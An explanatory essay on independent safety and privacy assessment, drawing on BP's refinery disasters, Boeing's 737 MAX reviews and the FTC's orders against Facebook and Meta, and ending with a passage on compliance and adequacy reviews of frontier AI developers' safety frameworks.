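An assessor of Facebook's privacy programme can sample from thousands of product reviews, but the failure that matters most at an oil refinery or an aircraft maker may happen once in several decades, so an assessor there may never see it.

### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose, with invented figures, that a badly run refinery has a 1 in 30 chance of a major explosion each year, and a well-run one has a 1 in 300 chance. The badly run refinery has a 93 per cent chance of getting through a two-year assessment without an explosion, since (29/30)² ≈ 0.93, and the well-run one has a 99 per cent chance. If an assessor initially thinks a refinery is equally likely to be well or badly run, two years without an explosion should lower the chance that it is badly run only from 50 to 48 per cent. After 20 years without one, the length of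 a typical FTC order, the chance is still 35 per cent.

The calculation for clean samples of privacy reviews gives an equally discouraging result for the refinery. It would need 89 clean years to show with 95 per cent confidence that its yearly risk was below 1 in 30. Combining the records of five refineries would cut this to about 18 years, but only if all five had the same yearly risk and that risk stayed constant.

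An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, then led an eleven-member inquiry, known as the Baker panel, into safety at all five of BP's US refineries. The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) states that equipment on the unit that exploded had released clouds of flammable vapour four times in the previous ten years. None of the clouds caught fire, so a count of explosions would not have included them.

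BP had mostly counted injuries. Its injury rates were better than the industry average and improving, and its executives took this as evidence that the refineries were safe. But most workplace injuries come from falls, strains and vehicle accidents. Preventing them takes training and protective equipment, whereas preventing an explosion depends on pressure valves, alarms, corrosion checks and the people who maintain them. The panel calls this second kind of work process safety. A refinery can have a low injury rate despite poor process safety, because explosions are rare and hardly affect the rate in a normal year. Even in its internal report for 2005, BP told a board committee that, leaving out Texas City, performance was "consistent with BP's historical improvement trend".

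### Indirect evidence of safety

Disasters are too rare for assessors to judge a safety programme by counting them, so assessors look for conditions that make a disaster more likely. Each kind of evidence can be misleading, so they need several kinds.

| Evidence | What the assessor can learn | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses and leaks | How often an accident almost happened, and whether anyone fixed the cause | A low count may mean that staff are afraid to report |
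| Overdue inspections and repairs | Whether the company keeps up with its own schedule | The schedule may be too lenient, or the database wrong |
| Emergency drills | Whether staff can carry out the plan, and how long it takes | Staff may have rehearsed, or the drill may be too easy |
| Surveys and private interviews | Whether staff understand the rules and trust managers with bad news | Opinions are not facts, and frightened staff may not answer |
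| Decisions to stop work | Whether someone junior can halt a job, and what happens to them afterwards | A written right to stop work may exist that nobody dares to use |

Near-miss reports are probably the hardest evidence to interpret. If reports double after a new manager arrives, the plant may have become more dangerous, or workers may trust the new manager enough to report more. An assessor can distinguish between these by comparing the reports with data that doesn't depend on workers, such as automatic pressure readings, and by asking workers privately what they leave out of their reports.

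Drills matter because normal operations reveal little about emergencies. Workers at BP's refinery in Carson, California, told the panel that their units had enough staff for ordinary running but not for an emergency. An unannounced night-shift drill would have tested that claim. To test stop-work rights, an assessor can ask for the last ten cases in which someone halted a job over a safety concern, then interview the people involved. If a large plant cannot identify ten such cases from a two-year period, the assessor should find out why.

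### How the Baker panel worked

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, had urged BP to commission and pay for the panel and to give it full access to data, records and employees. BP's money did not create quite the same incentive as an assessor's fee, because the panel was conducting a one-off inquiry and had no future contract to protect. The members included a union safety official, a former head of the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme and several process safety specialists. *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* praised the panel's work as thorough, independent and credible.

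The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people and reviewed over 340,000 pages. About half of the interviewees were hourly workers and contractors, who spoke without a lawyer or any representative of BP or the union in the room. Staff offered them anonymity and promised not to share the substance of the interviews with BP. Company lawyers attended the interviews with senior managers. The panel thought both groups were generally candid, but it could not compare what managers said in front of a lawyer with what they would have said alone.

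Outside engineers, in teams of five or six, spent two weeks at each of four refineries. At Texas City, BP asked the panel to rely on an auditor BP had hired under a settlement with the workplace safety regulator. The panel agreed on condition that the auditor had full access and that the panel's engineers could watch the work and do more if necessary. The engineers wanted to know whether the safety procedures worked in practice or were "paper systems". After finding a deficiency in one area, they moved on to another. This let them examine more areas, but their findings cannot provide a failure rate.

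The engineers made their most alarming discovery at Whiting, Indiana, on a tower with eight rupture disks. These are thin membranes, fitted below relief valves, that burst if the pressure in a vessel gets too high. If pressure builds up between a disk and its valve, it pushes back on the disk, which may then burst too late. Operators had recorded this pressure every quarter, and in every log for the previous two years it was too high at seven of the eight disks. An assessor who checked only that operators took the readings would have passed the control. BP corrected the fault quickly after the engineers pointed it out.

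### What BP's own figures had shown

BP already had better warning signs than its injury rate. At Texas City, leaks and other unplanned releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. In mid-2003, BP's safety staff told a committee of the board that they would monitor such releases, along with overdue inspections. The committee's later annual reports did not discuss the results of either. The report for 2003 did cite a fall in major equipment-related incidents across the company, from 63 to 37, but the panel thought year-to-year changes in such infrequent events were a poor guide to safety.

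The inspection figures were unreliable. Whiting's records showed 51,870 overdue pipe-thickness measurements at the end of 2005 and 4,060 six months later. BP gave the panel inconsistent figures for Whiting's pipes three times, and eventually blamed errors in a maintenance database. Toledo, in Ohio, counted individual measuring points, while Carson counted whole piping systems, which could each contain hundreds of points. Toledo's 1,803 overdue items at the end of 2005 may therefore have been a smaller backlog than Carson's 363.

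The Cherry Point refinery in Washington state reported almost no overdue inspections from 2000 to mid-2006, but the engineers found several overdue vessels and numerous overdue pipe inspections. Workers trusted management more at Cherry Point than at the other refineries, so the error probably had little to do with fear. Assessors still have to inspect the equipment where the safety culture is good, because the company's database may be wrong.

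The panel also found that reports of problems lost detail as they passed up to senior executives. BP combined the refineries' figures, so executives could not see which site was in trouble. Auditors reported overdue inspections at Texas City in 2001 and 2004, and at Whiting in 2000 and 2003. An assessor who reads only the latest audit would miss this pattern. A repeated finding usually deserves more attention than a new one, because it shows that the last repair either didn't fix the cause or was never made.

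### What the staff survey added

The panel wrote its own survey of 65 statements because it could not find a suitable one on process safety. Of 10,298 employees and contractors, 7,451 (72 per cent) took part. To protect anonymity, the panel published no results for groups of fewer than 15 people. The table gives the percentage of operators (the workers who run the equipment) who disagreed with each of three statements.

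| Statement | Carson | Cherry Point | Texas City | Toledo | Whiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refinery's culture encourages raising process safety concerns | 8 | 1 | 23 | 30 | 9 |
| After an incident, managers care more about correcting hazards than about blame | 16 | 7 | 46 | 50 | 25 |
| I can challenge refinery management over process safety without fear | 21 | 14 | 43 | 52 | 16 |

The differences between jobs were almost as large. At Texas City, only 7 per cent of operations managers disagreed with the first statement, compared with 23 per cent of operators. An assessor who interviewed only managers would have formed a much better impression of the site. The boss's rank mattered too. At Toledo, 25 per cent of operators felt unable to challenge their own supervisor, and about twice that share felt unable to challenge refinery management.

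These answers also help explain the lack of complaints. BP had a confidential hotline, but staff at the five refineries used it to raise only two process safety concerns in 2005 and four in the first nine months of 2006. Most of the hourly workers the panel interviewed had never heard of the hotline, and some who had heard of it doubted that it was anonymous.

The panel could not tell from the survey whether BP was worse than its competitors, because nobody had given it to workers at another company. Nor had anyone given it at BP before, so it showed no trend. The panel set its own thresholds, deciding that 20 per cent negative answers deserved attention and 25 per cent particular attention. Operators at Toledo gave worse answers than those at Texas City, where the explosion happened. The explosion came 14 months before the survey and may have changed people's answers. Even if it had not,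 five refineries and one disaster are too few to show how well such a survey predicts accidents.

The panel also acknowledged that it had no power to compel evidence and that BP withheld privileged documents and some emails. Without the refineries' detailed budget requests, it could not tell whether BP had ever refused safety funding to cut costs. Its terms of reference also barred it from assigning blame or determining the cause of the explosion. Its report is good evidence of weaknesses in BP's safety management in 2006, but much weaker evidence that any one of them caused the 15 deaths at Texas City.

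### Five years of follow-up and Deepwater Horizon

The panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report annually on progress, and that the board publish the reports. The Independent reported that BP accepted all ten recommendations. In May 2007 the board appointed L. Duane Wilson, a retired refining executive who had served on the panel, according to PI Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* (2007). He already knew the refineries and did not need time to learn what the panel had meant. But he was checking whether BP had carried out advice he had helped to write, so he might have been slow to notice any mistakes in it.

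Progress on the panel's recommendations did not mean that BP was meeting its legal duties. In October 2009, more than two years into Wilson's term, the workplace safety regulator proposed $87 million in penalties for Texas City, mostly because, it said, BP had failed to correct hazards as promised in the 2005 settlement. BP contested the penalties and later paid $50.6 million to settle that part of the case. A company can make real progress on a panel's recommendations while falling behind on what its regulator requires, so a monitor should at least know what those requirements are.

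On 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven people died, and the well leaked oil for 87 days. Managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without anyone missing a day's work because of an injury.

Wilson's remit covered five refineries and no oil wells, so the disaster raises doubts about the remit but is not evidence that he did his job badly. The panel had traced many of the refineries' problems to how senior management ran the company, including its trust in injury rates, its short-term focus and its habit of leaving local managers to decide what safety required. Those causes could easily have existed in the drilling business too. BP was also known to be poor at passing on lessons. After three accidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland,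 in 2000, it had learned that injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of a major accident, yet it continued to rely on them in Texas.

A wider remit might not have prevented the blowout. The crew and BP's supervisors misread a crucial pressure test that evening, and an expert who writes one report a year would not have been there to correct them. But an expert with access to the whole company could have asked, three years earlier, which warning signs the drilling managers were tracking. BP's board appointed a second independent expert, for drilling and production, in 2012. BP's guilty plea over the disaster then added a process safety monitor for its deepwater drilling in the Gulf. Each time, the oversight covered the kind of operation where the latest accident had happened. A cheaper precaution would be to require an assessor who finds a company-wide cause at one site to name the other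 parts of the business where it might also exist.

### Boeing's procedures and what staff understood

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf. In 2020 Congress ordered an expert review of how companies with this authority manage safety and whether the employees who give these approvals can do so without interference.

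The 24-member panel reported to the FAA in February 2024. It had reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, conducted over 250 interviews, and visited six Boeing sites. The Baker panel had interviewed nearly three times as many people at refineries with about 10,000 workers, whereas Boeing employed about 170,000. The Boeing panel therefore had a wider scope but much less evidence for each site, and could not have compared factories as precisely as the Baker panel compared refineries.

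Boeing's safety management system, as documented, followed the frameworks of the FAA and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. But interviews showed that the procedures and training were complicated and kept changing, and that employees were confused about their own part in the system. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else over safety culture. Some of the employees who carried out work on the FAA's behalf doubted that they could report problems without retaliation.

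In these interviews, assessors learn little by asking employees whether they know about the safety system, because most will say yes. It is more useful to describe a specific problem, such as a part that someone removed without recording it, and ask what the employee would do next. If ten people on the same production line give six different answers, the written procedure isn't working, even if it closely matches the international framework.

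On 5 January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, a door plug covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair without recording the removal, and had put it back without four bolts. This fits the panel's findings well, but the panel did not investigate the incident, so its report cannot show that confusion over the safety system caused it.

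The panel made 53 recommendations and asked Boeing to draw up a plan for them within six months. Two days after the report came out, the FAA told Boeing to produce a plan within 90 days that also covered the FAA's own factory audit. Boeing did not get an outsider like Wilson who had taken part in the review and would return every year. The FAA, which had delegated certification work to Boeing, was mainly responsible for follow-up.

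### The dispute over an outside monitor for Boeing

The criminal case over the crashes could have given Boeing an outside monitor. Boeing had avoided prosecution in 2021 through an agreement that did not require one. In May 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken that agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. In July Boeing agreed to accept a monitor for three years and to plead guilty to conspiring to defraud the FAA.

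Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal on 5 December 2024. He objected that the government would consider diversity when choosing the monitor. He also objected that the court would have too small a role in choosing and supervising the monitor, and could not make following the monitor's recommendations a condition of Boeing's probation. The first objection attracted more attention, but the second matters more for safety, because the choice of monitor makes less difference if the company can ignore the monitor's advice without consequences.

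The Justice Department dropped the guilty plea in May 2025 and agreed not to prosecute. Instead of a monitor, Boeing would hire an independent compliance consultant, who would recommend improvements and report to the government. The new title alone does not weaken the oversight, since Wilson was only an "independent expert". The consultant's value depends on what Boeing must show, whether the consultant can choose whom to interview, and what the government does if Boeing rejects a recommendation. But without a conviction, Boeing would not be on probation, so no judge could enforce the consultant's advice.

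Either arrangement would have been narrower than many relatives of the victims probably wanted. Boeing was charged with deceiving the regulator, so the monitor's main task would have been to check the company's safeguards against fraud. A monitor could have done that well without inspecting any aircraft. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he doubted that the new agreement would hold Boeing to account. By then, sixteen months after Boeing had agreed to accept a monitor, none had started work.

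## Reporting to the board and the regulator

An assessor cannot fix the problems it finds, so its findings matter only if someone with the power to act reads them. Under the 2020 order, Facebook's independent directors hear from the assessor every quarter, while the FTC normally receives one report every two years.

### What the directors hear

The independent directors' privacy committee must meet at least four times a year. Each quarter, management briefs the directors on the privacy programme, compliance with the order and material risks. The assessor also reports, with managers present, on the assessment so far and the risks it has found. The FTC requires both management and the assessor to discuss again any material risk they raised at an earlier meeting that still exists, so directors can count how many quarters a problem has lasted. A similar requirement would have made the repeated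 audit findings at BP's Texas City refinery harder to miss.

The committee must also meet the assessor without management in an executive session, which other independent directors may attend. The directors can then ask which documents are late, or whether a manager has pressed the assessor to soften a finding. Because the session happens every quarter, the assessor can raise a problem without alerting management by requesting a meeting.

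When the assessor finishes a full assessment, the committee reviews it with the assessor, including any material problems left over from earlier assessments, and asks the assessor privately about difficulties with management. Management must present its plans to fix the problems at that meeting or the next.

The clause on repairs is weaker than the others. Management has to review its plans with the directors, but the clause does not require the directors to approve them, set a deadline or ask the assessor's opinion. A careful committee would do all of this anyway and, in particular, would ask the assessor whether each proposed repair would have prevented the failure it is meant to fix.

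### How the report reaches the FTC

The assessor has 60 days after the end of the period to complete the report, and Facebook then has ten days to send it to the FTC. If the assessor discovers in the third month of a two-year period that a tool for deleting users' data doesn't work, the directors should hear about it within about three months, but the FTC might not hear for almost two years.

The FTC receives some information in between. Facebook must report misuse of data by outside developers within 30 days of confirming it, and Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance every quarter, according to MLex. But the certificate is management's own statement, and a broken deletion tool would not count as misuse by a developer. The FTC can also request the quarterly report on privacy reviews, or the assessor's papers, but its staff would need a reason to look for the problem. The assessment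 clauses do not require the assessor to warn the agency. A future order could require a warning about any material risk still unresolved after two quarterly meetings, which would give the company a few months to fix the problem first.

Facebook delivers the assessor's report to the FTC. Altering the signed report would be risky because the FTC can demand the assessor's copy, but Facebook can attach a letter that presents the findings as favourably as possible. The assessor could avoid this by sending the FTC a copy directly on the day it signs.

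### Writing a finding

The FTC requires the assessor to name its evidence and explain why that evidence is sufficient, but doesn't prescribe a layout for each finding. US government auditors describe the rule, what they found, the cause and the effect. A finding needs a little more than these four elements if it describes a problem that someone has to fix and the assessor will later retest. The table shows a finding about the invented company's "urgent launch" button, which let product teams skip the queue for a privacy review.

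| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The company must complete a privacy review before it launches any new or changed product. |
| Evidence | We took all 85 uses of the button from the system log, compared each with the review register and the live product, and interviewed nine engineers who had used it. |
| Exception | None of the 85 launches had a review beforehand. Teams reviewed 35 of them afterwards and never reviewed the other 50. Three of those 50 products collected users' exact location without telling them. |
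| Cause | Engineers built the button for security fixes, but the system accepts any launch and does not alert the privacy team. Product managers' bonuses depend on launch dates. |
| Severity | High. The failure exposed sensitive data and continued for two years, and the company's own testing missed it. |
| Repair | The company will stop the three products collecting location now and review all 50 by 31 July. By 30 September, the head of engineering will restrict the button to security fixes that do not change how a product uses data. |
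| Retest | In October, we will try to launch a test feature with the button. In January, we will check every use since 30 September. |

The cause given in the report largely determines what the company fixes. If the assessor had written that engineers forgot to request a review, the company would probably have retrained them and left the button as it was. When the explanation is something like "human error", the assessor should ask why one person's mistake could get a product past the control.

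The company should see a draft, because the assessor may have misread a log. It should be able to correct facts by supplying evidence, and to attach its own response if it disagrees with a finding's severity rating. The assessor should record every change it makes after discussing the draft with the company, and the reason for it, so that the directors and the FTC can find out why a rating went from "high" to "medium" after a call with the chief privacy officer.

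It is better for the company to propose the repair and for the assessor to judge whether it deals with the cause, because an assessor who designs the repair will later have to assess its own work. The assessor also needs to wait before retesting, since a fortnight of working correctly is little evidence that a control is reliable. If nobody uses the button between October and January, the assessor's own attempt will be the only evidence that the restriction works, and the assessor should state this in the next report.

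Finally, a closed ticket does not prove that a repair is complete. The company's claim to have fixed a problem is also a statement by management, so the assessor cannot rely primarily on it.

### Protiviti's first assessment

The first assessment under the 2020 order covered 25 October 2020 to 22 April 2021, the first six months of Facebook's new privacy programme. Protiviti (2021) dated its report 21 June, 60 days after the period ended. Facebook sent the report, which was more than 230 pages long, to the FTC ten days later, on 1 July.

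The privacy committee met Protiviti four times in the six months, twice as often as the order required. Facebook (2021) said in its covering letter that the assessor's comments during the work had led to immediate improvements "in multiple instances". Those improvements are a good reason to report every quarter. But an assessor who gives early feedback should still record the problems it found before the company acted on them, because the report covers the whole period.

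Protiviti judged the scope and structure of the programme to be "appropriately comprehensive". It found that the foundations were in place, "although their maturity and completeness vary", and that "substantial additional work" and more investment were necessary. Facebook's letter describes three themes:

- The central privacy organisation needed to become an independent compliance function. Protiviti had observed that in nearly all effective programmes, product teams carry out the daily controls, which leaves the privacy staff free to set standards and check the results.
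- People across the company needed to think in terms of risks and controls and to keep rigorous records. Without records, neither the company nor an assessor can show that a control worked.
- Facebook needed to automate more of its safeguards. MLex reports that Protiviti wanted faster progress in an area that appears to be this one.

PwC's report on the first 180 days of Facebook's earlier programme was favourable. The FTC's newer instruction to identify weaknesses probably explains part of the difference, but the two firms assessed different programmes, so the comparison cannot show how much.

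Six months is a short time to judge whether controls work in practice. A yearly control might have run once or not at all, so Protiviti could learn more about the programme's design than about its long-term performance. Facebook had some grounds for calling the weaknesses normal for a new programme.

Protiviti addressed its report to Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, and copied it to the privacy committee. Protti was one of the officers responsible for the assessed programme. He also signed the covering letter to the FTC and wrote the company's public summary. The letter shortened Protiviti's phrase "substantial additional work" to "additional work" and used "substantial" to describe Facebook's investments. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021) publicly described the weaknesses as "opportunities for improvement" and wrote that the company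 had already identified many of them itself.

None of this was false, and the FTC had the full report. Outsiders could not compare Protti's description with Protiviti's own words until that September, when MLex obtained a heavily redacted executive summary through a freedom-of-information request. An easy improvement would be to address the report to the chair of the independent committee and have management reply in a separate document.

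### From findings to a case against Meta

On 3 May 2023, the FTC used the report against the company, by then called Meta. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* proposed to rewrite the 2020 terms and gave Meta 30 days to explain why they should not be rewritten. The commissioners had "reason to believe" that Meta had failed to establish and implement an effective privacy programme.

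The FTC's preliminary findings of fact include more than 1,000 numbered paragraphs on the assessor's findings, covering areas such as risk assessment, privacy reviews, incidents, data deletion and training. The agency thought the weaknesses in Meta's oversight of outside developers were particularly significant, because the same area had led to its previous case.

The FTC also accused Meta of misleading users in two ways, and neither accusation depended on Protiviti's report. Facebook had promised in April 2018 to cut off an app's access to a user's data if the user had not opened the app for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving data until June 2020. In Messenger Kids, a service for children under 13, coding errors had let some children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved. Meta said it had found and fixed both problems itself and told the FTC about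 them.

Protiviti's report did not settle whether Meta had broken the order. An honest assessor of such a large company will always find some gaps or weaknesses, and the order does not define how serious they must be before the company no longer has the programme it promised. Protiviti found good foundations and substantial work remaining, so each side could quote part of its verdict.

The FTC based its argument partly on the "sheer number" of gaps and weaknesses, which is a poor measure. An assessor could report the urgent-launch problem as one finding about the button, or as three, covering the button, the missing reviews and the company's failure to notice. If regulators count findings, companies will press assessors to merge them, and a thorough assessor will make its client look worse than a lazy one. Regulators learn more from how severe each finding is and how long the company has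 left it unfixed.

### Meta's reply

Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) objected that the FTC had relied on an assessment of the first six months of a 20-year order just before the assessor was due to report on the next two years. That two-year period had ended about eleven days before the FTC acted, so the FTC would have had the new report by early July. Unless the redacted parts of its order give a reason for urgency, the agency could have waited two months and learned whether Meta's repairs had worked.

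Meta also said people had already spent more than 200,000 "audit hours" on the second assessment. PwC's first assessment took a team of 13 about 15 weeks, or roughly 7,800 hours at 40 hours a week. Meta's figure is about 26 times as large for a period four times as long. Meta did not explain whether the hours included its own staff, and the number of hours does not show what the assessor found.

In April 2024, after several extensions, Meta filed its formal 847-page response to the preliminary findings. Meta (2024) claimed that it had addressed all of the 2021 findings and that the 2023 assessment affirmed the programme's original design and its "Continued Growth and Maturation". The public version keeps the headings for these claims but blacks out most of the argument under them.

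The headings are weak evidence, given how Facebook had paraphrased the 2021 report. The 2023 assessment should be much better evidence, because an assessor working under the order could not rely solely on Meta's word that it had fixed a problem. The FTC, unlike the public, can read that assessment and check whether Protiviti's original findings reappear in it.

### The proposal to stop new products

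The most drastic change the FTC proposed would have barred Meta from releasing any new or modified product, service or feature until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied with the order and had no material gaps or weaknesses. Another proposal would have banned Meta from making money from data it collected from under-18s, even after they turned 18.

A pause is attractive because executives would then want the repairs as badly as the privacy staff did. Repairs that might otherwise be put off from one quarterly meeting to the next would become the company's most urgent project. The FTC had already tried a $5 billion penalty, and the programme that followed still had many gaps, although it was only six months old when Protiviti assessed it.

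The pause would also put heavy pressure on the assessor. Meta said in 2023 that it reviewed an average of 1,200 products and features a month, and the lack of one signature could hold up all of them. The company would still choose and pay the assessor. The FTC would also be returning to certificates, which it abandoned after the 2012 order, and this one would be harder to give honestly because a programme that covers so many launches may never be free of material weaknesses. An honest assessor might therefore refuse to sign for years, and the pressure to sign would lead more accommodating assessors to gradually stop classifying weaknesses as material.

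A narrower pause would avoid much of this. If the assessor found that Meta could not monitor outside developers, the FTC could stop new data-sharing with developers until a retest showed that the monitoring worked. Meta could still launch other products. The assessor would only have to provide evidence on whether the monitoring worked, rather than vouch for the whole programme.

### Who can change the order

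Meta regarded the consent order as a contract and argued that the FTC could not change its terms without Meta's agreement. It said no company would pay $5 billion to settle a case if the government could later rewrite the settlement.

On 10 January 2025, the commissioners rejected this challenge to the FTC's power to hold the proceeding. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* relied on a federal law that lets the agency modify its orders when changes in fact or law require it, or when the public interest does. The agency also pointed out that Facebook had accepted in its 2011 settlement that the FTC could modify the resulting order like any other. The commissioners did not rule on whether Meta's programme was ineffective or whether the proposed changes were justified.

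Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed that the FTC could modify the order but objected to its habit of calling this "enforcement", because only a court can compel a company to obey an order or fine it for disobeying. His distinction applies here because the FTC had used Protiviti's findings to seek stricter terms, not a penalty. Losing the right to launch products could still cost Meta more than a fine.

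Meanwhile, Meta was trying to stop the proceeding in court. Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the 2020 settlement, ruled in November 2023 that he had no jurisdiction over the FTC's proposed changes. Two days later, Meta filed a separate suit arguing that the proceeding was unconstitutional. In March 2024, another judge refused to halt the proceeding, and the federal appeals court in Washington also declined to halt it while Meta appealed.

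In May 2025, the appeals court hearing Meta's challenge to Kelly's ruling decided that the lower court did have jurisdiction, because of a provision in the 2020 settlement, according to MLex's *Meta’s US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025). Meta then renewed its request to stop the FTC from reopening the settlement. The government opposed the request in April 2026, arguing that Meta had settled knowing that the agency could modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). On 12 November 2026, Meta's lawyer told a federal judge that only his court, not the FTC, had jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Mathur-Ashton's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* (2026).

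Three and a half years after the order to show cause, the parties were still arguing about who should decide the case. Under the order's timetable, Meta's assessor should have finished two more assessments since the 2021 report, so the original findings cannot show how well the programme works today.

The FTC could avoid some of this delay by writing repair deadlines into its original orders. If a company agreed to fix every high-severity finding within six months, missing that deadline would be a violation, and the government could go straight to court without the FTC having to reopen the settlement. It would also be easier for a judge to decide whether the company had met the deadline than whether its whole programme was effective.

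### Whether enforcement makes companies less open

Meta warned that the FTC's action sent a "chilling message" to American businesses about working with the agency. Meta had an obvious interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable because staff already have reasons to be guarded with an assessor whose papers the FTC can read.

A company has more reason to disclose a problem if the assessor is likely to find it anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assessor has a 1 in 5 chance of finding a problem and that disclosing it would lead to $10 million in regulatory costs. A company that cared only about money would hide the problem unless being caught would cost it more than $50 million. If direct technical testing raised the chance of discovery to 1 in 2, the company would disclose the problem whenever being caught would cost it more than $20 million.

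The FTC can therefore encourage openness by improving the assessor's access, punishing concealment more heavily or reducing the consequences for companies that disclose problems. The proposed pause would have made those consequences much more severe, since revealing one material weakness could have stopped every launch.

Promising never to act on an assessor's findings would be worse, because a company that can ignore its assessor without consequences has little reason to spend money on fixing what the assessor finds. PwC warned about Facebook's deals with device makers in 2013, but Facebook went on to make similar deals with dozens more.

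A sensible policy would be lenient about a new weakness that a company disclosed and repaired on time, and reserve the harshest measures for weaknesses that the company hid, repeated or left unrepaired. Harm to users would still count. Parents relied on Facebook's promise about Messenger Kids, and the company's later honesty did not undo the unapproved chats, though it might justify a smaller penalty.

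By this standard, the FTC's use of the 2021 report looks premature, because the agency did not wait for the assessment that would have shown which weaknesses Meta had repaired. It is unclear whether the FTC's use of the report made Meta less open. The FTC could investigate by comparing the assessor's records from before and after May 2023. If Meta started to hand over documents later or claim privilege more often, that would be some evidence that it did.

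### How much the public should see

In 2013 Facebook prepared the redacted copy of PwC's first report and sent it to the FTC with the full version. The FTC made the final decisions about what to redact from the 2021 report, but the public learned little more. MLex found that even the numbers of documents Protiviti had reviewed and people it had interviewed were blacked out. So was the description of how Protiviti had tested whether outside apps could exceed the limits Facebook set for them, a test of great interest after Cambridge Analytica.

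The FTC may have had little choice about what to redact. According to MLex, a 2019 Supreme Court decision requires the agency to accept a company's view of what is confidential unless it can show that the company does not treat the information that way. In the show-cause case, Meta again argued that details of its privacy programme, systems and project plans were competitively sensitive. In its public order, the FTC even blacked out the number of gaps and weaknesses Protiviti found, so readers cannot judge the agency's claim that the number was alarming.

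Some of this secrecy protects users. Without it, hackers could exploit weaknesses that the company has not yet fixed, and dishonest developers could learn how to avoid the assessor's tests. It is much harder to see how a competitor could benefit from knowing whether Protiviti interviewed 20 people or 200. Without such numbers, outsiders cannot tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one, so an assessor that does superficial work has little reason to fear for its reputation.

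Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". After either of the last two opinions, the auditor must recommend specific measures, and the company has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out or why it will not.

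The platform must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential information and details that would create security risks, but it must send the complete versions to the regulators and explain what it removed. Outsiders can therefore compare how different auditors tested the same legal duty without making a freedom-of-information request.

The first of these reports appeared in late 2024, and many carried a negative overall opinion. This may not mean widespread failure, because under the EU's detailed audit rules a negative conclusion on a single duty makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that fails one duty out of 50 gets the same overall result as one that fails 30. In PwC's reports on Facebook, by contrast, a favourable overall opinion hid a serious failure. Readers learn more from the separate conclusions than from the overall opinion,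 and the EU platforms have to publish those conclusions.

Publication also has drawbacks. An auditor who expects journalists to quote the report may write more cautiously, and a company may fight harder over the wording. A regulator can reduce these problems by publishing in stages. It could immediately release the number of interviews, the sample sizes, the exceptions and the severity of each finding, and hold back technical details until a retest shows that the repair has worked.

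Meta has since accepted a partial version of this in another case. On 26 August 2026, a federal judge approved its settlement with 29 US states over harm to children and teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026) explains that Meta and a committee of the states will jointly choose an outside auditor, who will publish an executive summary of each report. The auditor will also review Meta's plans for correcting material gaps, which the 2020 order leaves to management and the directors.

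## Testing a frontier AI developer's safety programme

An assessor of a frontier AI developer usually has to work from a safety framework that the company wrote. The assessor must therefore decide at the start whether to check that the company follows the framework (a compliance review) or that the framework is good enough (an adequacy review).

### Choosing between compliance and adequacy

Compliance is easier to assess because the developer's framework sets the standard. If a developer has promised to test whether each new model can help build biological weapons before releasing it, the assessor can compare the test dates with the release dates, and a second competent assessor should get the same answer.

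In an adequacy review, the assessor must judge whether those tests would catch a dangerous model, and experts can disagree about that in good faith. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives the example of testing a model's knowledge of pathogens. A high score may mean the model could help someone make a weapon, or only that it knows a lot of microbiology.

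Vague promises make even compliance hard to judge. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) quotes a clause under which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions. Anthropic could consult nobody and still comply. The paper suggests that companies name the conditions that would trigger a consultation. Until then, the reviewer should report the promise as untestable and not count it as a pass.

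A compliance review also misses changes to the standard itself. Suppose a company's framework requires it to hold back any model that solves more than 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. A new model solves 26 per cent. On Monday the company raises the limit to 30 per cent, and on Friday it releases the model. A reviewer who checks the release against the framework in force on Friday will find no violation. The standard can also loosen without an edit to the framework, because some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have already released.

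The reviewer can reduce this problem by testing each version of the framework for the period it was in force, as the FTC requires for revised safeguards at Facebook. The report should list every change, who approved it, and which test results the approver had already seen. The company may have had a good reason to raise the limit, such as discovering that the hacking tasks were faulty, but readers would at least know that it did so after the model had exceeded the old one. A sensible schedule would be a compliance review every year and an adequacy review whenever the company changes a risk threshold, a test or a required safeguard.

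### How a compliance review could work

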